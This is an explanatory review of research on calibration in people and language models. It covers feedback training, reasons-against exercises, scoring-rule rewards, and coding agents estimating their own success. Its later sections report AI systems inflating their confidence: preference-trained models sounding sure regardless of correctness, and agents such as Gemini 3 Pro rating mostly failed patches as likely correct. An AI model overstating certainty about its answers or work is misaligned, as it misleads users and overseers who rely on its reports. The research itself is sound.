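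A model that omits expressions of certainty or doubt can still sound sure. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatically confident ones. They also prompted GPT-4o to express certainty or doubt in its answers in five languages. When it expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It expressed doubt more often in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were also more likely to disregard doubt in Japanese. A translated "I think" may therefore convey a different level of confidence from the original.

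Wording that matches a model's confidence may not be enough to improve a user's decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave their own answers and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants' answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside the experiment, a user who recognised a doubtful answer could look it up or ask someone else.

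## Training with feedback

People rarely see a tally of how often they were right when they felt sure. Psychologists have tried giving them one to see whether this feedback improves their calibration. Developers can do something similar with a language model by rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately.

### What people learn from a calibration graph

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people answer 200 two-option general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, participants received a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy, along with measures such as their Brier score and overconfidence. An experimenter discussed the results with them for 5 to 10 minutes. Nobody told them which answers were right, so the feedback did not teach them the facts being tested.

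The participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The benefits carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought such rapid improvement suggested that people were simply adjusting the numbers they reported, such as writing 80% where they would once have written 90%. But the improvement failed to carry over to some other tasks, so they noted that the error might instead come from how people weigh evidence. A simple adjustment could also fail to carry over, because subtracting 10 points helps on questions hard enough to make people overconfident but hurts on easier ones.

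A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this explanation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained participants three months to a year later and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including the two researchers. The test had 500 questions, such as which of two cities had more people. The researchers called a question hard if the two numbers, such as the cities' populations, were close together, so they didn't have to sort questions by how many people got them right.

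| | Untrained | Trained | Calibration researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Share of answers given at 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity to difficulty is the change in average confidence between hard and easy questions, divided by the change in accuracy. Perfect calibration requires a sensitivity of 1. Months after training, participants still claimed certainty less often than untrained people, and were usually right when they claimed it. But their confidence was no more sensitive to difficulty.

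Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also estimated how hard a test would have to be for each group to show no overconfidence on average. Untrained people would need to get about 78% of the answers right, trained people 63% and the researchers 58%. If $A^*$ is this level of accuracy, $s$ is the group's sensitivity and $A$ is its accuracy on some other test, then a straight line through the results gives

$$\text{overconfidence}=(1-s)(A^*-A)$$

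For tests of different difficulty, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy on the test | Untrained | Trained | Calibration researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 points | 2 points | −1 point |
| 70% | 5 points | −5 points | −5 points |
| 80% | −1 point | −12 points | −9 points |

Training removed most of the error on hard tests and created a similar error on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff recognised this problem and suggested that the trained group might have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones they had trained on, where they answered 67% correctly in the last round.

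The eight calibration researchers had all become underconfident, apparently because they were determined to avoid the error they studied. Similar people at a research institute had been severely overconfident before they knew about calibration. Reading about overconfidence may therefore be enough to lower confidence, though these researchers were not typical readers. They were also the group most sensitive to difficulty, but they weren't randomly assigned to that group, so their knowledge of the research may not explain their sensitivity.

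### Lower confidence or better judgement?

Feedback on calibration contains no information about the questions, so there is little reason to expect it to improve discrimination. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared this feedback with teaching people about the subject. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Each student judged 100 slides before the training and 100 afterwards.

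One group received personal calibration graphs and a few minutes of advice, especially about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another attended a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. The researchers had selected equal numbers of easy and hard slides using an earlier group's answers. The table gives the results before and after training, with confidence calculated by adding overconfidence to accuracy:

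| Training | Slides | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | Hard | 56% → 58% | 75% → 69% | 19 → 11 points |
| Calibration graph | Easy | 73% → 75% | 77% → 72% | 4 → −2 points |
| Art lecture | Hard | 57% → 71% | 75% → 90% | 18 → 18 points |
| Art lecture | Easy | 74% → 81% | 78% → 92% | 4 → 11 points |
| None | Hard | 58% → 60% | 77% → 77% | 19 → 17 points |
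| None | Easy | 75% → 79% | 80% → 82% | 5 → 2 points |

The graph lowered the students' confidence by about 6 points on hard slides and 4 on easy ones, although it needed to fall much more on the hard slides than on the easy ones. The graph didn't improve discrimination. The art history lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides, but it raised confidence by about 15 points at both levels of difficulty. On the easy slides, confidence rose twice as much as accuracy, so the students became more overconfident.

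The graph's effect is less certain than the group's before-and-after comparison suggests. The graph reduced overconfidence on hard slides significantly more than no training did. But on a broader measure of calibration, which counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, its advantage over no training was not statistically significant. Stone and Opel also describe an experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people predicted football games. Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence, but feedback on discrimination improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

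A commercial course had a similar effect on professionals. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after an online course that takes three to four hours. The analysts took six practice tests, and the course showed them the correct answers and how their results compared with their confidence.

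The course also taught participants to check a stated probability by imagining two bets. Someone who says she is 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and winning $1,000 if a wheel with an 80% chance of success comes up. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her figure. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it.

Before and after the course, the analysts judged true-or-false statements about the populations of cities and gave 90% ranges for other cities. They had been overconfident in their ranges, which became wider and better calibrated after the course. But the course made them more underconfident on the true-or-false questions, where they had already been underconfident because they got about 80% right. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because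 underconfidence on one task offset overconfidence on the other.

Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence instead of teaching analysts to judge when they were likely to be right. They had no control group, so some of the change might have happened without the course. Even so, using two tasks exposed a problem that a test of ranges alone would have missed.

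### Weather forecasters, physicians and a one-hour course

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. The US National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain nationwide since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed forecasts from regular operations and experiments and concluded that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

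Physicians did worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead. Their main error was overestimating the probability of pneumonia in outpatients who might have had it. But they were sensitive to how much each symptom's presence or absence changed that probability, and they seemed to correctly use information about how common pneumonia was.

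The usual explanation for the difference is feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while a physician may never hear from a patient who recovers at home. The number of outcomes also matters. If forecasts of 80% come true only 70% of the time, it takes about 84 of them to bring the standard error of the observed rate down to 5 points, half the 10-point gap. A forecaster could collect these in a few months or years, but a physician who confirms one comparable diagnosis a month would need seven years.

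This comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two jobs differ in other ways. Missing a case of pneumonia can be worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so physicians may have raised their estimates to justify caution. Still, Kelly and Mandel list racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as other well-calibrated groups, and they too learn quickly whether they were right.

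Forecasting courses usually teach people how to make better judgements as well as how to report them. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested such a course in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to the course, which took less than an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's.

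One principle of the course was to start from how often similar things happen. Chang and colleagues apply it to the US claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, 3 of 18 Middle Eastern countries had such weapons, or about 17%, which is odds of 1 to 5. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, an analyst would need evidence 95 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it didn't. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered such a starting point.

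A reduction in average overconfidence probably explains little of the course's benefit. Untrained people working alone in the tournament were overconfident by only 4.3 points. Removing a constant error of that size would lower the Brier score by $0.043^2$, or 0.0018. If the control group's score had been as low as 0.15, a 6% improvement would be 0.009, five times as much. The rest must have come from better discrimination or from correcting larger errors that don't show up in the average. Chang and colleagues didn't establish which parts of the course helped.

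### Feedback that rewards sounding sure

Feedback can also teach people to be overconfident if it rewards something other than accuracy. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had advisers try to sell their advice. Advisers were overconfident, and this helped them sell. They became more overconfident when several of them competed for customers than when each was paired with one customer.

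Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, an account of this research, describes a game in which customers tried to guess weights and could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's answer. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Answers did not become more precise when customers could only take or leave one adviser's advice. In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

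Preference training puts language models in a similar market. Human raters compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. In the usual method, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

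The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Suppose two answers have the same content but one sounds surer, and raters choose the surer one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Sounding sure can then raise the score of every answer by 0.41, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Training can turn this mild preference into a model that sounds sure almost every time. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving too far from the original model. Training that fully optimizes this objective multiplies the odds of choosing the surer answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the original model sounded sure half the time, $\beta=1$ would raise that to 60%, the same rate at which raters chose the surer answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds would be about 58 to 1, and the model would sound sure 98% of the time.

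In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this bias in real reward models, which favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. The researchers tried two corrections on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One trained the reward model on examples that included confidence levels, so that it would reward high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. The other adjusted each reward according to the stated confidence and whether the answer scored above or below the recent average. Both reduced calibration error, and performance stayed similar to that of standard training. But both still depend on the reward model to score good answers above bad ones, so they can't correct confidence in a false answer that the reward model scores highly.

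Post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text, also seems to harm the calibration of token probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it, on a subset of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Post-training included more than training on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't show which part caused the increase.

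Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute such changes to preference collapse, in which a model learns to favour one answer far more strongly than it should. The calculation with $\beta=0.1$ shows how this can happen. The researchers improved calibration by training models further on questions from a particular field. Up to a point, they could do this without reducing accuracy, but further training for accuracy made calibration worse unless they added a direct penalty for calibration error.

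Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most widely used tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right then expects

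$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and at 90% it costs 9. This gives the model a reason to decline when it isn't sure enough. It doesn't reward the model for telling the user whether an answer has a 76% or a 99% chance of being right.

### How a scoring rule trains a model's confidence

Developers can train stated confidence directly by using a proper scoring rule as the reward. The model works through a question with a known answer several times, giving an answer and its confidence in that answer each time. A program checks each answer and calculates a reward. The developers then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely, and repeat this with many other questions.

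Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $p$, whatever the value of $c$. The model would get the same reward whether it stated 5% or 100% every time, so the reward gives it no incentive to state accurate confidence. If training makes the model's confidence drift upwards, the reward won't correct it.

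Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error used in the Brier score from the reward for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

$$p-\bigl[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\bigr]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $c=p$, so the model earns the most by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Expected reward without the Brier term |
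|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A single right answer scores higher at 100% confidence than at 60%. Reporting honest confidence scores better only over many answers, when the occasional large losses from overconfidence outweigh its small gains.

The reward for a right answer is still necessary. With the Brier term alone, the model could give an absurd answer to every question, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. With both terms, the best possible expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability honestly.

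This reward can also improve discrimination, but only if the model can recognise its weaker answers. Suppose it gets 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, in equal numbers, and starts by saying 95% every time. Lowering its confidence to 60% on every question raises the average reward by $0.35^2$, or about 0.12. Learning to say 80% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones adds only another 0.04. The largest and easiest gain therefore comes from lowering average confidence, much like the improvement people made after their first calibration graph. Unlike the graph, the reward continues to encourage discrimination after the average is right.

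Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and in a separate experiment on mathematics. Expected calibration error was:

| Training questions | After right-or-wrong training | After training with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The training didn't reduce accuracy. When the model attempted a question several times, giving more weight to the more confident attempts improved accuracy. That couldn't happen if training had only lowered every confidence level by the same amount, because the attempts would keep their relative weights or become equally uncertain.

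*ConfTuner* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies a Brier score without rewarding whole attempts. The model has already answered, and the researchers look at the probability $\pi_k$ it gives to each possible confidence level $k$, from 0 to 100. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training reduces

$$\sum_{k=0}^{100}\pi_k\left(\frac{k}{100}-y\right)^2$$

If the model gives a 70% probability to saying "90" and a 30% probability to saying "50", and its answer is wrong, the loss is $0.7\times0.81+0.3\times0.25$, or about 0.64. Training shifts probability towards "50" because that reduces the loss. Over many answers that are right 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model says "60". Li and colleagues report better calibration on several kinds of reasoning tasks. They could also apply the method to answers from GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change.

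### Transfer to other subjects and formats

Calibration training for people transferred poorly to new kinds of questions, but early results for models are better. Damani and colleagues found that their training also improved calibration on types of questions it hadn't included, while training that scored answers only as right or wrong made it worse. But calibration errors were still much larger on these questions than on the training questions, and the model could still give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

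In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated forecasting questions from news articles and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them, using a reward that combined accuracy with a Brier score. The training improved the model's accuracy and calibration in predicting later events. It also improved calibration on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which don't involve forecasting.

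This transfer is wider than what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in people. It isn't enough to show that a model has learned when it is likely to be wrong, because lower confidence alone would reduce calibration error on most difficult tests.

Michael and colleagues gave six question sets to eleven models. Confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 12.7 points, counting both overconfidence and underconfidence. If training lowered every model's confidence by 10 points on every question, the average gap would fall to 10.3 points, but underconfidence would rise from 5 points to 15 on the science questions and from 12 to 22 on the reading passages. A researcher who tested only the harder sets would miss this increase and conclude that the training had transferred well.

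A fair test of transfer should therefore include questions the model finds easy, as the analysts' true-or-false questions did by accident. If the training transfers, confidence should rise where the model was underconfident and fall where it was overconfident. The researchers should also report discrimination on each new task, since a blanket reduction in confidence would leave discrimination unchanged.

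Training may transfer better in models than in people because models can get more feedback, and feedback on each answer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered at most 2,200 questions and received 11 summaries. They did not know which answers were right, so they had to work out for themselves which had been too confident. A model in training can make far more attempts, and each reward depends on whether that particular answer was right. It can therefore learn to be less confident in certain kinds of answers, whereas a person mostly learns from a graph to be less confident in general.

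A person trained with feedback has to remember to apply what she learned, and may not see that it applies to a new task. Training a model changes the weights it uses for every task, so the effect doesn't depend on a reminder, as it does when a model has only seen its failures in a prompt.

If developers train a model's confidence with a scoring rule and then train the model on human preferences, the preference training may reward it for sounding sure and undo some of the improvement in calibration. Developers who want to know whether an assistant is well calibrated need to test the fully trained version that people will use.

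## Asking why the answer may be wrong

Training with feedback takes many questions with known answers. A quicker remedy is to have people think of reasons why an answer may be wrong before they say how sure they are. A user could try this on a single question, or ask a chat assistant to do the same.

### Reasons for and against

The remedy comes from a theory about why people are overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people rely more on evidence for their answer than on evidence against it. In their account, a person searches her memory until she settles on an answer, then reviews the evidence to decide how sure she is. Once she leans towards an answer, she may search mainly for support, and she may ignore contrary evidence during the review.

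In their first experiment, 68 people answered two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten in the usual way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings. They rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, then chose an answer and stated their confidence. The researchers allowed about three minutes per question, which some participants found annoying.

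To see what changed, Koriat and colleagues used a formula from 1973 that splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\mathrm{BS}=a(1-a)+C-R$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers. $C$ is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, so it measures poor calibration. $R$ measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, which is a form of discrimination. The results were:

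| | Usual way | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| $a(1-a)$ | 0.233 | 0.221 |
| $C$ (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| $R$ (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Better calibration accounted for a little under half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from higher accuracy and better discrimination, but either of those changes could be due to chance. Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, with 4.0 from more right answers and 2.3 from lower confidence.

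The participants received no feedback, so they can't have learned to report lower confidence by seeing their results. Koriat and colleagues concluded that at least part of overconfidence comes from how people weigh evidence. The benefit was about as large as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training study, where overconfidence on questions of similar difficulty fell from 6.3 points to 2.0.

A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Another 200 people answered 30 questions in the usual way and 30 with a new instruction. This time they chose an answer first, then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each:

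| Reasons written | Overconfidence | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The improvement in $C$ was statistically significant only among people who wrote a reason against their answer. Koriat and colleagues inferred that writing a supporting reason has no effect because people already think of one, and that writing an opposing reason causes the improvement. If writing a supporting reason has no effect, that also counts against the idea that people improved just because they worked harder.

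The second half is less certain than it looks. $C$ fell by 0.006 both among people who wrote one reason of each kind and among those who wrote only a reason against, so the fact that only one of these improvements was significant may be due to chance. The researchers had expected both groups to improve. They noticed that people who wrote one of each often used the reason against only to qualify the reason for. In a follow-up, 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration didn't improve.

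Some people also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 told to write an opposing reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the main analysis excluded those 11 people.

The ratings from the first experiment fit the theory of a biased review. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at only −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it and at zero with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons makes people less confident in general, but that they still use supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.

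If that is right, the exercise works partly by lowering every confidence rating. But the correlations may exaggerate this. People chose their answers after listing the reasons, and someone who found a very strong reason against one answer would usually have chosen the other. Few strong reasons against the chosen answer would then remain to affect confidence in it.

### Other alternatives and missing facts

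Psychologists later applied a similar instruction to social judgement. They asked people to consider the opposite when evaluating new evidence on a social issue or testing their impression of someone's personality. This reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The instruction may work better because it tells people what to do, while people who are told to be fair may believe they already are.

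Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, argued that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite one, leads people to imagine several alternatives. That would make the method easier to use on questions with many possible answers, which have no single opposite.

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues proposed in *Known Unknowns* (2015) that people also neglect evidence they don't have. Someone deciding which of four cars has the largest engine might realise that she doesn't know what one of the models is. Unlike a reason against her answer, this missing fact could favour any of the cars. Thinking about it should therefore lower her confidence without changing her choice.

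In the first study, 134 students listed their reasons for being more or less confident on three questions, then rated how much each reason concerned something unknown. Each additional point on the seven-point scale was associated with 3.8 points less overconfidence. How strongly the reasons supported the chosen answer did not predict overconfidence. This was only a correlation, so people who already felt unsure may simply have mentioned more unknowns.

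The next two studies therefore told people what to list. In one, 254 people answered four-option questions after listing two reasons for options they had rejected, two unknowns, or nothing. In the other, 250 people answered ten two-option questions in the usual way and then ten with one of the two instructions:

| Questions | What people listed | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
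| Four options | Nothing | 37.6% | 61.1% | 23.5 points |
| Four options | Reasons for rejected options | 44.2% | 61.4% | 17.2 points |
| Four options | Unknowns | 41.3% | 56.8% | 15.5 points |
| Two options | Nothing, then reasons for the rejected option | 63.5% → 62.6% | 68.0% → 66.0% | 4.5 → 3.4 points |
| Two options | Nothing, then unknowns | 62.3% → 62.0% | 67.8% → 62.8% | 5.5 → 0.8 points |

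Arguing for another option had inconsistent effects. When questions had four options, it raised accuracy by 6.6 points, presumably because some people changed their answers, but left confidence unchanged. When questions had two options, it lowered confidence slightly and didn't raise accuracy. Listing unknowns lowered confidence by 4 to 5 points in both studies, so it looks like the better remedy, although neither study found a significant difference between the two instructions in the overconfidence that remained.

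As with calibration training, a fair test has to include questions on which people are not overconfident, to see whether the instruction makes them underconfident. Walters and colleagues did this in their last study, which drew questions at random from nine topics. They used a split-sample method to identify the topics on which people are normally overconfident, so that chance in sorting the topics couldn't produce the improvement.

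On the four subjects where people were overconfident, which included calories and atomic weights, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other five, people were already underconfident by 2.6 points, and listing unknowns increased this to 3.9. The instruction therefore lowered confidence mostly where it was too high, unlike the course for Canadian analysts, which made them more underconfident on questions they found easy. The evidence that listing unknowns had a larger effect on the overconfident subjects is borderline, since the difference between the two reductions was 7.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 14.8.

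Listing unknowns can help only people who know enough to recognise what is missing. In an example from Walters and colleagues, an analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may realise that she doesn't know whether it has enriched uranium. Someone who doesn't know that such weapons need it wouldn't list it.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents could estimate their chances of success, and whether telling them to look for faults improved the estimates. Coding agents are models that work through a programming task in many steps. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files.

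GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it read the record of what the agent had done so far. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) without running the tests.

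The review after the work came in two versions. In the ordinary version, the researchers told the model to examine the patch and estimate the probability that it was correct. In the critical version, they told it that its job was to find problems, such as unusual cases the patch didn't handle, and to report them before giving its estimate. The average estimates were:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
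|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Before it started, Gemini 3 Pro estimated that it was almost certain to succeed. After an ordinary review, it still estimated a 77% chance of success, but only 22% of its patches worked. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

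The estimates made during the work show that lower confidence can improve calibration without helping to predict which tasks will fail. Between the first and last checks, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 41 points on average, and its expected calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21. But its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so by the end its estimates could hardly separate successes from failures. Its confidence fell more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Perhaps unfinished work simply looks bad to a reviewer.

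These estimates fell, whereas the Claude Sonnet models studied by Barkan and colleagues became more overconfident as they worked. Those models judged their own progress while working, but here a separate copy of the model read the record. The tasks and models also differed, so the two studies can't show which difference explains the different results.

### Finding errors or lowering every number

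Looking for bugs produced the best calibration for all three models. Its effect on discrimination was less consistent:

| Model | Method | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the work | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the work | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ordinary review | 0.66 | 0.51 |
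| Gemini 3 Pro | Looking for bugs | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the work | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary review | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Looking for bugs | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better when they estimated their chances before the work than when they reviewed the result in the ordinary way, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. On one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the solution depended on an exact setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

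With only 100 tasks, none of these differences in AUROC is statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 in the ordinary review.

If the critical instruction helps a model find errors, its estimates should fall more for patches that fail than for patches that work. Kaddour and colleagues compared the two:

| Model | Fall in estimate, working patches | Fall in estimate, failed patches |
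|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered all its estimates by about the same amount, so the instruction improved its calibration only because most of its patches failed. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, as they would if they had found real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant, though Claude's came close.

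The critical review did find real faults in some cases. One task required a library catalogue to return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line change and gave an 85% chance that it was correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out and gave 25%, and the patch did fail.

A developer can also lower a model's confidence estimates without a critical prompt. After Platt scaling, the correction that fits a formula to past results, GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the critical review. The 0.01 figure is probably too optimistic, because luck alone would move the success rate in a new sample of 100 tasks by about 4 points on average. The researchers probably fitted the correction to the same tasks on which they tested it. Still, a correction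 based on earlier tasks would probably calibrate this model better than the critical prompt.

The Brier scores show that the estimates carried little information about individual patches. Claude's critical review scored 0.26, worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by giving every Claude patch a 27% chance, the actual success rate. Giving every patch the review's own average estimate of 47% would also have done better, scoring 0.24. The other two models' critical reviews also scored worse than their own average estimates would have, by a wide margin in Gemini's case.

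Combining estimates improved either calibration or discrimination, but not both. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates before and after the work, calibration error fell from 0.42 in the ordinary review to 0.32, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.57. When they took the higher of the two, the AUROC rose to 0.68 but the calibration error was 0.44. A developer deciding which patches to check first might prefer the higher estimate, even though it is less well calibrated.

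The critical review also took more work than the ordinary review, averaging 23.4 steps and $0.52 compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23. Koriat and colleagues could separate the effect of effort from that of criticism because some of their participants wrote supporting reasons, but Kaddour and colleagues had no such comparison. Telling a model to spend 23 steps looking for evidence that a patch works would show whether the extra work or the critical instruction made the difference.

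GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%.

These results don't include the test that Walters and colleagues gave people. All the tasks were hard for the models, so almost any reduction in confidence would have improved calibration. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates depended so little on whether its patches worked that they might stay about the same on easier tasks. If 90% of the patches worked, an average estimate of 73% from the ordinary review would be 17 points too low, and an average of 61% from the critical review would be 29 points too low. A user who relied on those estimates would waste time checking good work.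 If the estimates rose on easy tasks and the critical instruction lowered them only slightly, that would be much better evidence that the instruction helps the model find errors.

Finding a fault and correcting it are also different skills. Kaddour and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often did worse after trying. An assistant told to criticise its answer may therefore give a more reasonable confidence level but a worse answer, so researchers testing self-criticism need to report accuracy too.

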